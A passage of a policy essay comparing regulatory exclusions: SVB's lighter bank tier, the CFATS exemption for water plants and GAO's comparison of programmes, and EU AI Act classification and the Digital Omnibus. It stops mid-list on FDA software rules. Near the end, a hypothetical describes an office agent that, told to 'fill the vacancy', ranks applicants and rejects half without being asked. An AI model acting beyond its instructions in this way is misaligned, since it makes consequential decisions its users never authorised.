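American banking law has long sorted companies by size. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed in March 2023 after Congress and the Federal Reserve had loosened the rules for banks of its size. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress had ordered enhanced supervision of banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets. A 2018 law raised the general threshold to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve apply enhanced standards to groups between $100 billion and $250 billion. In 2019 the Fed sorted large banks into four categories, and Silicon Valley Bank later entered the one with the lightest enhanced standards.

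The Federal Reserve's review of April 2023 compared the rules that applied to SVB with those it would have faced without the changes of 2018 and 2019:

| Requirement | Without the changes | As it was |
|---|---|---|
| First capital plan due | April 2019 | April 2022 |
| First stress test by the Fed | 2020 | 2024 |
| The bank's own capital stress tests | Twice a year | None after 2018 |
| Internal test of cash needs in a crisis | Monthly | Quarterly |
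| Liquidity coverage ratio | Full | None yet |
| Unrealised losses on securities available for sale | Deducted from capital | Not deducted |

The liquidity coverage ratio compares the assets a bank can quickly turn into cash with the money likely to leave it during a 30-day crisis. The full rule requires a ratio of at least 100 percent. SVB's would have been about 91 percent in December 2022 and 83 percent in February 2023, a shortfall of about $14 billion in February. In every month the Fed examined, SVB would have passed the reduced version of the rule, which counts only 70 percent of the outflow.

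SVB wasn't subject even to the reduced version of the banking rule when it failed. A bank in its category had to comply only if it also relied on at least $50 billion of certain short-term funding. SVB, which was growing fast, met that second condition in December 2022, but it would not have had to comply until the last quarter of 2023, and it failed before then. California's AI law also combines two conditions with a delay.

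The older rule had used "or" where the newer one used "and". It imposed the full ratio on banks with at least $250 billion in assets or at least $10 billion in foreign exposure. SVB's assets never reached $250 billion, but its foreign exposure had exceeded $10 billion since 2020. Adding an alternative condition can only widen a law's coverage, and here it would have covered SVB, which the size test missed.

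The Fed treated the lighter tier as one cause of SVB's failure, but not the main one. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* lists four causes: (1) SVB's directors and managers failed to manage its risks; (2) supervisors didn't appreciate how vulnerable it had become as it grew; (3) they didn't do enough to make it fix the problems they found; and (4) the Fed took a lighter approach after the 2018 law and changed how it supervised banks. In the cover letter to the review, the Federal Reserve (2023) called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement". SVB had failed to manage the risk of rising interest rates and depended heavily on uninsured deposits, whose owners have a strong reason to withdraw them at the first sign of trouble.

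Other readers gave the 2018 law even less weight. The American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute, accepted the criticism of managers and supervisors but argued that the list of causes should include inflation and the Fed's own interest-rate rises instead of deregulation. bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, called the conclusions about a change in supervisors' attitude interesting but "nebulous". The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) acknowledges that its staff wrote the review in under seven weeks and with the benefit of hindsight.

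The liquidity figures support a middle position. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March 2023, about three times the February shortfall, so meeting the full ratio would not by itself have stopped the run. SVB also lacked the liquid assets to pass the internal stress test that the lighter rules required, so a stricter rule might have changed little if supervisors had failed to enforce it. But SVB would have had to publish its full ratio every quarter, and investors could have reacted to a bad figure without waiting for supervisors. The Fed claims only that the old requirements "may have" left SVB with more capital and liquidity, and adds that SVB might have kept its foreign exposure below $10 billion to avoid them.

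When the review came out, Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said that stronger standards should apply to more banks (Sagalow 2023, S&P Global). In July 2023 the Fed and two other regulators proposed making all banks with at least $100 billion in assets count unrealised losses on available-for-sale securities against their capital. By the end of 2024 they had not adopted the proposal, and Congress had not lowered the $250 billion threshold.

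## Chemical facilities excluded from the stricter law

CFATS, the chemical security programme, exempted whole classes of sites because other laws or agencies already regulated them, whereas size tests exempt a company because it is small. A waterworks could hold as much chlorine as a nearby factory and have none of the duties that CFATS placed on the factory. In September 2020, GAO compared CFATS with three of the programmes that applied to excluded sites, and in January 2021 it extended the comparison to eight.

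### How CFATS sorted chemical plants

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran CFATS from 2007 until July 2023, when Congress let it expire. The programme worked in five steps:

1. DHS listed 322 chemicals and set threshold quantities for them.
2. A site that held a listed chemical at or above its threshold filled in an online survey, giving its location, its chemicals, their quantities and how it stored them.
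3. DHS estimated the site's risk. It put high-risk sites into four tiers, with the most dangerous in Tier 1, and required no security plan from the rest.
4. A high-risk site assessed its weaknesses and wrote a security plan to meet 18 performance standards.
5. Inspectors checked the plan on site before DHS approved it, and came back regularly to see whether the site was following it.

Some chemicals had more than one threshold because DHS considered several kinds of attack. For chlorine gas, the threshold was 2,500 pounds for an attack that releases the gas on site and 500 pounds for theft. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2007) counted only chemicals in transport packaging, such as gas cylinders, towards a theft threshold. For certain chemical weapons and their ingredients, a site had to add up all its holdings, and the threshold for the total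 was 100 grams.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, managed the programme. According to its *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Tiering Methodology*, DHS estimated risk from how vulnerable a site was, how likely an attack was and what an attack would do. Much of the method is sensitive or classified, so outsiders can't check whether DHS put sites in the right tier.

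Only about 7 percent of the sites that reported were high-risk and needed a security plan. The threshold quantities worked as a first filter, which is how Heim and Koessler want compute thresholds to work.

If a site ignored the survey, DHS could presume that it was high-risk, fine it and even order it to stop operating. But DHS had to know that the site existed, and it hadn't known about the fertiliser depot that exploded in West, Texas, in 2013.

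The 18 standards covered matters such as fences, locks, background checks, cybersecurity and record-keeping. Each one set a required result and let the site choose how to achieve it. A university, for example, had to control access to its chemicals but didn't have to put a fence around the campus.

### Who was excluded, and why

The statute excluded five groups of sites, whatever chemicals they held:

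| Excluded group | Number of sites in GAO's 2020 study | Who regulated them instead |
|---|---|---|
| Public water systems | About 150,000 | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) |
| Wastewater treatment works | More than 25,000 | EPA |
| Sites under the Maritime Transportation Security Act | About 3,000 | Coast Guard |
| Defence and energy department sites | About 80 active energy sites; defence sites not counted | The departments themselves |
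| Sites with NRC security rules | 69 fully excluded, about 1,500 partly | NRC, or a state acting under an agreement with it |

GAO explains that exclusions like these can prevent duplicated or conflicting requirements. Water industry associations defended their sector's exclusion on those grounds. One told GAO that CFATS would add to its members' paperwork without improving security, because some of them already had to follow two EPA programmes.

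CFATS also had a more careful way to avoid duplication. A site inside the programme could rely on security measures designed by another agency or an industry body, but only if officials had determined that they provided equivalent security. The Code of Federal Regulations contains no such test for the excluded groups, so a water plant was exempt even if the other laws that applied to it were much weaker. It didn't have to fill in the survey either, so DHS never worked out whether it was high-risk.

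Some exclusions covered only part of a site. If a university ran its own water system, the chlorine that disinfected its drinking water was exempt, but the university had to report the chlorine for its swimming pool if the amount was large enough. At one site divided by a highway, the Coast Guard regulated the side next to the water and DHS regulated the other side.

### The same chlorine under different laws

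Water treatment plants use chlorine to kill germs. Attackers in Syria used it as a weapon in April 2018, killing dozens of people.

Two EPA programmes matter most for the security of excluded water plants. The Risk Management Program aims to prevent accidental releases. Sites with more than 2,500 pounds of chlorine must estimate the effects of the worst possible release and plan how to prevent accidents. America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 requires drinking-water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess the risks from attacks and natural disasters, write an emergency plan, and certify to the EPA that they have done so. The certificate contains little more than the system's name, the date and a statement that the work is complete. EPA officials told GAO that they don't review the assessments or check that the security measures in the plans exist.

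Suppose a factory, a drinking-water plant serving 10,000 people and a wastewater plant all keep the same amount of chlorine in cylinders and use it in a single process. While CFATS was in force, these were their duties under the three programmes:

| Chlorine at each site | Factory | Drinking-water plant | Wastewater plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 pounds | Survey for DHS, then a security plan and inspections if high-risk; accident rules | Accident rules; risk assessment and emergency plan | Accident rules |
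| 1,000 pounds | Survey for DHS, then a security plan and inspections if high-risk | Risk assessment and emergency plan | None |

The wastewater plant is excluded from CFATS, and its 1,000 pounds of chlorine are below the threshold of the accident rules. The EPA set that threshold for accidents, in which a small amount of chlorine does less harm, and had no reason to consider how much a thief would need.

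The EPA counts the amount of a chemical in each process, while DHS counted the total across the site. A plant with 1,500 pounds in each of two separate processes would have exceeded DHS's release threshold but not the EPA's.

Quantities between the two thresholds may be common. In a 2017 survey by the American Water Works Association, 100 of the 129 drinking-water systems that replied stored more than 500 pounds of chlorine gas. The respondents weren't a representative sample of the roughly 50,000 systems that supply people's homes.

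### How GAO compared the programmes

Three analysts at GAO separately read each programme's rules and guidance and decided which of the 18 CFATS standards it matched. They resolved their disagreements, and a senior lawyer reviewed the result. A programme matched a standard if it required or authorised similar actions, even if only in limited circumstances or for a different purpose.

| CFATS standards | Number | Maritime law | EPA accident rules | Water Infrastructure Act |
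|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter, critical assets, access, delaying an attack, shipping and storage, theft, insider sabotage | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Emergency plans, monitoring and warning systems | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cybersecurity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reporting incidents, investigating them, naming responsible staff, keeping records | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Security training, background checks, extra protection when threats rise, response to specific new threats | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
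| **Total** | **18** | **18** | **13** | **10** |

The two EPA programmes have nine matches in common, so together they match

13 + 10 − 9 = 14

standards. Neither matches the four in the last row before the total. Those four mostly concern people who mean to do harm, which is what one would expect to be missing from rules about accidents. A background check does little to stop a valve from leaking, but it may keep a saboteur away from the valve.

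GAO's count of 14 matching standards out of 18 makes the EPA programmes look closer to CFATS than they were. The accident rules require some sites to control who enters areas with hazardous processes, and GAO counted this requirement towards six standards, including those on theft and sabotage. EPA officials said the requirement was meant to keep support staff from entering by mistake. Without it, the accident rules might have matched as few as seven standards.

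The accident rules matched 13 standards, but eight of those matches applied only to processes in the EPA's strictest category, which included about half of the processes at water and wastewater plants. A wastewater plant outside that category was subject to rules matching only five standards, because the Water Infrastructure Act places no requirements on wastewater plants.

The scores don't measure how binding a programme is. In the 2021 GAO study, the government's pipeline security programme, whose guidelines are voluntary, matched 17 standards, more than either EPA programme. The scores also weight every standard equally, so keeping records counts as much as checking staff for links to terrorism.

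DHS told GAO that GAO had overestimated how much the actual requirements of CFATS and the other programmes overlapped. DHS was defending CFATS against the charge of duplication, but if it was right, the water plants lacked more than four of the standards, and their exclusion was harder to justify. GAO replied that a match didn't mean two requirements were the same, and that it had not judged how well any programme worked.

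Two water associations argued that plants could fill the remaining gaps by following the American Water Works Association's voluntary security standard. GAO agreed that this standard matches all 18 CFATS performance standards, including those for training and background checks. But nobody knows how many plants follow it, and EPA officials considered it less comprehensive than CFATS.

### Where an exclusion worked

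The maritime law matched all 18 standards because DHS had modelled CFATS on it. Waterfront sites must appoint a security officer, assess their risks and follow an approved security plan. Workers who enter secure areas alone need an identity card, which they get only after a check for criminal history and terrorist ties. The Coast Guard inspects each site every year and can impose fines.

Unlike the maritime law, CFATS required sites to guard specifically against the theft of chemicals. Coast Guard officials told GAO that theft is less of a danger when cargo is passing through a site than when it is stored there for a long time, and that the controls on restricted areas help prevent it. Officials from both agencies thought the two programmes gave similar levels of security, as did all three industry associations that GAO interviewed whose members had experience of both.

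Based on a sample of 115, GAO estimated that about 12 percent of the waterfront sites held enough of a listed chemical that, without the exclusion, they would have had to report under CFATS. The true share could be anywhere from 7 to 19 percent. Applying CFATS to those sites would have added a second set of inspectors but little extra protection.

In 2011, experts from Sandia National Laboratories visited 11 of the excluded nuclear sites to see what chemicals they held. None of the four power plants exceeded a CFATS threshold, but six of the seven sites that make or process nuclear fuel did. NRC experts then evaluated security at those six and judged it comparable to what CFATS required. Because the NRC was assessing sites under its own rules, this was a weaker check than an outside review, but it was more than the water plants had.

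The maritime law and CFATS were both written to stop deliberate attacks, and officials inspected sites under both. Officials also inspect sites under the EPA's rules, but those rules are meant to prevent accidents. The Water Infrastructure Act deals with attacks, but nobody checks what the plants do about them.

### How large the gap was

At least 1,100 drinking-water facilities and 500 wastewater plants held enough of a listed chemical to exceed a CFATS threshold. GAO took these figures from the EPA's records of sites under the accident rules, which cover only 137 of the 322 CFATS chemicals and leave out sites that exceed only the theft threshold. The total number of such facilities must therefore have been higher than 1,600.

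Not every site that exceeded a threshold was high-risk. Of the sites that reported, DHS classed 7 percent as high-risk. At that rate, only about 110 of the 1,600 plants would have needed a security plan. The share might well have been higher, because many water plants are close to large populations. In 2008, DHS estimated that several thousand water and wastewater plants exceeded a threshold and that many would be high-risk. GAO declined to publish the detailed estimates because the data were old and many plants had since switched to safer chemicals. Surveying the water plants, as DHS did other sites, would have produced a better estimate.

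DHS offered excluded plants voluntary help. Its security advisers visited sites of all kinds and went through more than 100 questions with the owners. The questions matched 14 of the 18 CFATS standards, including training and background checks, so a visit could expose weaknesses that the EPA programmes didn't address. Between March 2017 and April 2020, the advisers assessed 389 water and wastewater facilities, but only 65 of these were known to exceed a CFATS threshold. Those 65 were about 4 percent of the 1,600, and at that rate the advisers would have needed about 75 years to reach them all.

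DHS could have made better choices about which water plants to visit by using the data the EPA sent it every month on sites under the accident rules. It used that data to find companies that had failed to report under CFATS, but not to choose plants to visit. DHS officials pointed out that chemicals are only one risk at a waterworks, since terrorists could also attack pipes and pumping stations. With 116 advisers for the whole country, they also had to turn down many requests. Both points are fair, but neither justifies ignoring a list of the plants with the most dangerous chemicals.

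### Duplication at the sites CFATS covered

Congress excluded five groups of sites from CFATS, but many of the sites still covered had to follow several programmes. GAO found at least 550 of these among 3,300 high-risk sites, including 250 under hazardous-waste rules, 200 under the EPA's accident rules and 75 under explosives rules.

One site's representative complained that the site had to write a new document for CFATS with information it had already given to the explosives regulator. Another said CFATS officials had rejected a security plan written for the Department of Transportation, so the site had to write a second one with the same contents. CFATS officials said they accepted other programmes' documents where they could. But they had no list of which ones were acceptable, and their regional offices sometimes interpreted the rules differently.

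The figure of 550 was far too low. GAO had to match sites by name and address because the programmes had no common identification number, and a company could be listed as "XYZ" in one database and "XYZ, Inc." in another. When the agencies later matched their own records, they found that other programmes also covered more than 2,000 of the 3,300 sites, according to a GAO status update. Until then, they hadn't known which of their sites another agency also regulated, so they couldn't say whether the various laws together provided adequate protection.

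### The EPA's objection

In March 2010, senior EPA and DHS officials told a Senate committee that the exclusion of water and wastewater plants was a critical gap in chemical security. A report that both agencies signed in 2014 proposed working with Congress to remove the exclusion.

In 2021, GAO recommended that the two agencies assess the gap together and, if they confirmed it, draft a legislative proposal. DHS agreed, but the EPA did not. The EPA said that the agencies had already told Congress about the gap, that GAO's own analysis was enough to start a discussion, and that drafting laws was Congress's job. It was willing to address any gaps with its existing powers.

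GAO answered that it had not tried to identify every gap and that the two agencies had better data on how vulnerable the plants were. When their officials testified in 2010, neither agency had done an assessment to support their testimony. GAO also noted that federal agencies routinely propose legislation to Congress, and said that using existing powers would satisfy the recommendation if those powers were adequate.

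Congress already knew there was a gap, as the EPA said, but it didn't know how many plants were dangerous or what protection they lacked. It would have needed both facts to decide whether new rules were worth their cost. The EPA accepted the recommendation in August 2021, and experts from the two agencies concluded in October 2022 that there were security gaps.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

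When legislators exclude a system from an AI law because another law covers it, they assume that the other law is strict enough. The water plants show that such an assumption can go unchecked for more than a decade, even when the officials in charge doubt it.

The invented power-grid controller described at the start is excluded from an AI law because an energy law applies to it. The energy law may require backup equipment and emergency plans for blackouts caused by storms or broken parts, but not tests of whether an outsider can manipulate the controller. A regulator could check this with GAO's method, listing the AI law's duties and looking for each one in the energy law. The regulator would also need to record whether each duty is binding, which systems it applies to and who checks compliance, because GAO's scores alone made the EPA programmes look stronger than they were.

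The laws' thresholds also need to be compared. The wastewater plant with 1,000 pounds of chlorine had no duties under any of the three programmes because it was excluded from one and too small for another. An AI system could similarly go unregulated if it is excluded from the stricter law and its sector's own law applies only to large companies or to products above a certain price.

The maritime example shows that an exclusion can spare companies duplicate work with little loss of safety. It would therefore be careless to abolish every exclusion in an AI law, or to assume that all of them are harmless.

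### Where it breaks down

Stealing chemicals or radioactive sources removes them from the site, so an inspector who counts the containers in a storeroom will notice the theft. An AI model can be stolen by copying it, and an inventory would then show nothing missing. For open-weight models, a comparison of site security rules would leave out most of the danger.

Responsibility is also easier to divide for chemicals than for AI because chemicals are stored in physical places. DHS could regulate a university's swimming pool and leave its drinking water to the EPA because the chlorine for each was in different containers. A company may use a single AI model both to advise doctors and to approve loans. A different regulator can supervise each use, but a flaw in the model affects both uses, and the regulators may both lack the power to make the developer fix it.

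The amount of a chemical is also a better guide to its danger than training compute is to an AI model's. Other things being equal, 5,000 pounds of chlorine can poison more people than 2,500 pounds, and chlorine is no more poisonous now than it was in 2007. After officials compared the maritime law with CFATS, their conclusion would hold until one of the laws changed or attackers found new methods. An AI model can gain abilities through further training or new software tools while the law stays the same, so a sector law that was adequate when legislators wrote the exclusion may be inadequate two years later.

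GAO's evidence also concerns only what the law required of plants. GAO did not measure how secure the excluded plants were, and some may have protected themselves well without a legal requirement. The disasters it cites to show the danger of chemicals include no terrorist attack on an American water plant. The chemical case is therefore good evidence that an exclusion can leave similar sites with unequal duties, but it can't show how much harm an exclusion in an AI law would cause.

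## AI systems left to sector law or excluded altogether

The EU AI Act contains an exclusion similar to the one for American waterworks. It leaves AI in cars and aircraft to transport law, and since July 2026 it has left AI in machinery to machinery law. The exclusion applies to AI systems, the finished applications that people use, which have separate rules from the tiers for models. A system falls into the strict "high-risk" tier because of its purpose, regardless of the compute used to build it or its maker's revenue.

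### Two routes into the high-risk class

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) sets out two routes. The first runs through Annex I of the Act, a list of EU product-safety laws. An AI system is high-risk by this route if it meets both of these conditions:

- it is a safety component of a product under one of those laws, or is such a product itself;
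- the law requires an independent body to assess the product.

Much of the AI in regulated products fails one of the two conditions for high-risk classification. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) therefore describes high-risk systems as only a subset of the AI in these products.

The second route is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and insurance, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The invented power-grid controller would be high-risk in the EU because Annex III includes safety components in the supply of electricity. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses.

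The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data, keep documentation and logs, and make sure people can oversee it. These duties begin on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

### Cars, aircraft and trains

Annex I of the AI Act has two sections. For products under the laws in Section A, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, the Act applies together with the product law. Section B lists mostly transport laws, covering cars, tractors, motorcycles, aircraft, trains and ships' equipment. A car's automatic braking system can be "high-risk" under the Act, but the Act's high-risk duties don't apply directly to its manufacturer.

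The AI Act amended the transport laws so that the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under those laws for AI safety components. Legislators expect the transport laws to incorporate matching requirements "in due course", but set no date. They also missed parts of the aviation law, and in July 2026 they had to extend this obligation to seven more of its articles.

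Leaving aircraft to aviation law may well be sensible. Aviation authorities certify designs before anyone flies in them, and EU law has long required airlines and manufacturers to report safety incidents. For similar reasons, the Coast Guard's rules for waterfront chemical sites were a good substitute for CFATS, but GAO concluded this only after comparing the two sets of rules. A comparison for aircraft would have to cover problems peculiar to AI, such as a vision system whose training images included very little snow.

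### The transfer of machinery to Section B

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B. In the introductory recitals, the legislature argues that the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation might overlap and that machinery makers need simpler rules. Eurogip, a French workplace safety organisation, explains that the move exempts machinery from the AI Act's technical obligations.

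The same recitals also contain the best argument against the move. They describe the AI Act's requirements as covering risks specific to AI, including bias, unpredictable behaviour and attacks by outsiders, and as complementing the product laws "without duplicating them". If so, a machinery maker who follows both laws has more paperwork but doesn't do the same work twice, and removing one of the laws removes protection. The legislature evidently saw this danger, because it ordered the Commission to write AI requirements into the machinery law and gave "to avoid a legal gap" as a reason for the deadline.

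The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records 423 votes for the Omnibus, 57 against and 174 abstentions. Members voted on the whole package, so the result doesn't show how many of them accepted the argument about duplication.

### A factory robot under three laws

Suppose a company sells a robot arm with an AI camera system that stops the arm when a person comes too close. The camera system is a safety component. If an independent body also had to assess it, the AI Act's high-risk duties would have applied to it directly before the Omnibus.

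The table compares those duties with what the Omnibus requires of the machinery law, and shows what would happen if a similar system were part of an aircraft. "Copy" means the Commission must reflect the relevant parts of the duty in the sector's rules by 2 August 2028. "Consider" means the Commission must take the duty into account when it writes rules on AI, but has no deadline for doing so.

| AI Act duty | What it means for the robot | Machinery law | Aviation law |
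|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Work out how the camera could miss a person, and reduce the danger | Copy | Consider |
| Training data (Article 10) | Include people who are kneeling, carrying boxes or wearing protective clothing | Copy | Consider |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Show how the system works and meets the rules | Copy | Consider |
| Automatic logs (Article 12) | Make the system record what it detected | Copy | Consider |
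| Instructions (Article 13) | Tell the factory how accurate the system is and when it may fail | Copy | Consider |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Let a worker understand the system and stop it | Copy | Consider |
| Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity (Article 15) | Work in poor light and resist tampering | Copy | Consider |
| Quality management (Article 17) | Follow written procedures for design, testing and changes | Copy | Not mentioned |
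| Keeping the logs (Article 19) | Store the records for a set time | Copy | Not mentioned |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Collect data on how the system performs in factories | Copy | Not mentioned |
| Serious incidents (Article 73) | Report injuries to the authorities | Copy | Not mentioned |
| Duties of the business using the system (Article 26) | The factory must assign a trained overseer and tell its workers about the system | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

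A sector can have a rule that is "not mentioned", as aviation does for incident reports. The machinery law already requires manufacturers to assess a machine's risks, keep a technical file and supply instructions. But it has no real counterpart to the AI Act's rules on training data, which matter a great deal for this robot because if nearly all the people in the training images are standing up, the camera may not detect a mechanic lying under the conveyor belt.

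The duties in the last row fall on the factory, but the machinery law applies to businesses that make and sell machines. General workplace law would still require the factory to train its staff and warn them of dangers, though those duties were not written for a machine whose errors may be hard to predict.

If the Commission meets its deadline, there will be no gap in protection, because the AI Act's own duties for products would not have started before 2 August 2028 either. But the Commission could miss the deadline, and Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can block the new rules within two months. The Omnibus has no clause that would bring the robot back under the AI Act in the meantime. The Commission also has some freedom to decide which requirements are "relevant". Since it is to add "health and safety requirements", it might leave out protections for workers'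 other rights, which the AI Act also covers.

Even so, machinery is in a better position than the American water plants were. Congress excluded those plants without requiring anyone to bring the weaker laws up to the level of CFATS. For machinery, the Omnibus sets a date and a standard of protection "consistent" with the AI Act, but cars and aircraft have neither.

### Other changes to the product route

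For the laws that stay in Section A, the Omnibus takes the safer course of requiring a check before any exemption. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which AI Act duties can be limited because a product law gives equal or better protection. An exemption may not reduce the overall level of protection. This resembles the equivalence test that CFATS applied to sites inside the programme. Each duty is assessed separately, so a medical-device maker could be excused from a second set of technical documents and still have to check its training data.

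The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI that a manufacturer uses solely for convenience, efficiency, performance or quality control, with no bearing on safety, no longer counts. The European Union considered the old definition too vague and likely to make systems high-risk without good reason. But a system is still a safety component if its failure would endanger people's health or safety. For example, a program that saves electricity by choosing which lift answers a call probably doesn't qualify. If the same program could make a lift move with its doors open, it would be a safety component regardless of how the manufacturer describes it.

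Products no longer count as high-risk by this route if they need an independent assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

### The provider's own finding

Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a system listed in Annex III from the high-risk category by concluding that it poses no significant risk. Annex I systems have no such exemption. An exempt system must carry out a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing a person's judgement, or prepare for an assessment that somebody else will make. Systems that profile people don't qualify.

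In hiring, for example, a program that converts CVs to a common format probably qualifies, but one that scores applicants on their work history and personality does not, because scoring them this way is profiling.

The provider does not need any official's agreement before putting the system on the market. It writes down its assessment, which the authorities can ask to see, and registers the system in an EU database. The Omnibus removed two items from the registration form, the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of countries where the system is available. The provider must still state which of the four conditions it relies on, but a journalist or a rejected applicant will no longer find its explanation in the registration.

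Registration gives regulators a list of providers that have used the exemption, which DHS never had for the water plants. But the list includes only providers that recognise their system is in Annex III. A provider that wrongly decides its product isn't a hiring tool, for example, won't register it. California's working group had a similar concern about laws that let companies decide whether they are covered.

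The online guide *Article 6(1)* gives the maximum fine for a wrong classification as €15 million or 3 percent of turnover. Large companies face the higher figure and small companies the lower. The Omnibus extended the lower cap to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small-business category. For one with €100 million in turnover, that cuts the maximum from €15 million to €3 million.

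### Military, national security and research

Article 2 of the AI Act excludes systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company operates them. For example, the Act doesn't cover software for analysing drone footage if a company sells it only to armies, but it does apply if the company also offers the software to the police.

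The AI Act excludes military and national security systems because the EU treaties leave national security to national governments, and because legislators considered the international law of armed conflict a better fit for weapons. Avoiding duplicate rules had little to do with it. Some governments may have good rules of their own, but the exclusion doesn't require these to be as strict as the Act, and it applies even where a government has none.

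Article 2 also excludes AI systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. The biological models that fall below every compute threshold may therefore be excluded on this ground too. If a university builds one only for research, the Commission can't regulate it by designation, because none of the Act applies. Commercial research is also exempt until the product is put on the market or into use. That exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so a company can't use it to test a trial version on public roads.

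### Systems already on the market

High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin don't have to meet them unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The exemption covers a whole product line, so a company that has sold one unit before the starting date can keep selling units of the same type and model, with no new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. Suppose two companies make equally good programs for ranking job applicants. The first sells one copy in November 2027 and ten thousand in 2029. The second makes its first sale in January 2028, so only the second has to check its training data and set up a risk management system.

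The Omnibus postponed this cut-off along with the duties. The cut-off was originally 2 August 2026 for both annexes, and it is now 16 months later for Annex III systems and two years later for Annex I systems. Until then, a first sale exempts the product line.

New safety laws normally exempt old products, since a manufacturer can't easily redesign a machine that is already in somebody's factory. That reason is weaker for unsold copies of software. The rule may also discourage improvements. A provider who finds that its program treats older applicants unfairly might have to redesign it to fix this, but a significant redesign would trigger every duty at once, so the provider may prefer a small patch.

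### Why intended purpose suits agents badly

Both routes depend on a system's intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider therefore controls the proxy used to classify its own system. This seldom matters for a lift brake, which has one use, but it matters much more for a general-purpose agent. Such an agent is a language model connected to tools such as a browser, a mailbox and a file store, and it can carry out a long series of steps without further instructions.

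According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), it is unsettled whether a provider can avoid the high-risk class just by declaring that its agent is for something else, or whether authorities may consider how people actually use it. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, if a provider presents its system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Prohibiting a use in the terms of service doesn't help if the advertising promotes that use.

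Take an office agent that an employer uses to rank job applicants, which is a listed use:

| How the provider presents the agent | Is it high-risk as sold? | Who has the provider's duties? |
|---|---|---|
| For any office task, with no limits | Yes | The agent's maker |
| The terms forbid hiring, but an advertisement shows a recruiter using it | Yes | The agent's maker |
| All materials clearly exclude hiring and every other listed use | No | Probably the employer |

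In the third case the employer has changed the system's intended purpose, and under Article 25 anyone who turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one in this way becomes its provider. This is a heavy burden for a company that only bought a subscription, because it would have to document a system it didn't build and assess training data it has never seen.

The draft gives agent makers a strong reason to choose the third option. If they all did, hardly any general-purpose agent would be high-risk as sold, but people would still use them for hiring, credit and education. Customers would then have the duties, often without knowing it. But treating every unlimited agent as high-risk would impose hiring, credit and policing requirements on a product that most people use to arrange meetings. I can't see a wording of "intended purpose" that avoids both results, because the same product has both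 kinds of use.

*Mind The Gap* (2026) also notes that nobody can list an agent's uses in advance, because the agent works out its own route to a goal. Suppose an agent's maker has excluded hiring as a use, but a manager asks the agent to "fill the vacancy in accounts", and it scores the applicants and rejects the lowest half. The manager never asked for a ranking. It isn't clear that anyone "modified the intended purpose", and the Commission is still preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

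The draft doesn't bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

### Dividing duties between the model's maker and the builder

Three companies may be involved in one agent. The first trains the model and has the duties that apply to the model's tier. The second builds the agent on that model and has a provider's duties if the agent is high-risk. The third uses the agent in its business and has a deployer's lighter duties, unless it changes the agent's purpose.

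*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) advises companies that supply agents to ask what their customers will use them for, since classification depends on the application, not the technology. A company that builds on another company's model can ask this more easily than the model's supplier can, but it often can't see inside the model. The Act therefore requires a company that supplies a model or tool for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access it will give. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. The Omnibus made it possible to fine companies that break this rule.

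When a customer turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one, the original provider must also hand over documentation, explain known failures and allow tests. This duty doesn't apply if the provider clearly specified that nobody was to make that change. The maker of the office agent in the third row of the table could therefore use the same disclaimers to keep the agent out of the high-risk class and to avoid the duty to help an employer who makes it high-risk. The employer might still be entitled to information under the rule on suppliers, but the Act doesn't specify how the two provisions interact.

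Supervision is divided just as unevenly. The Omnibus made the Commission's AI Office the only supervisor of systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. If a start-up builds an identical system on the same model, a national authority supervises the system while the AI Office supervises the model. National authorities still supervise products under Annex I, critical infrastructure and certain systems used by police, courts and banks, regardless of who made the model.

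This is fragmentation as GAO defines it, and a flaw in the model could appear in both agents. National authorities can ask the AI Office to investigate a system it supervises, and the Office must say within four months whether it will. This helps an authority that suspects a breach by the model's maker, but it is less useful to one that is investigating the start-up and finds that the fault lies in the model.

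### A heart-risk program in the United States

American medical law excludes some software by changing the definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the Food and Drug Administration issued on 29 January, explains the four conditions that Congress set. Software is not a device if it

1. doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors;
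2. displays or analyses medical information;
3. supports or gives recommendations to a health professional;
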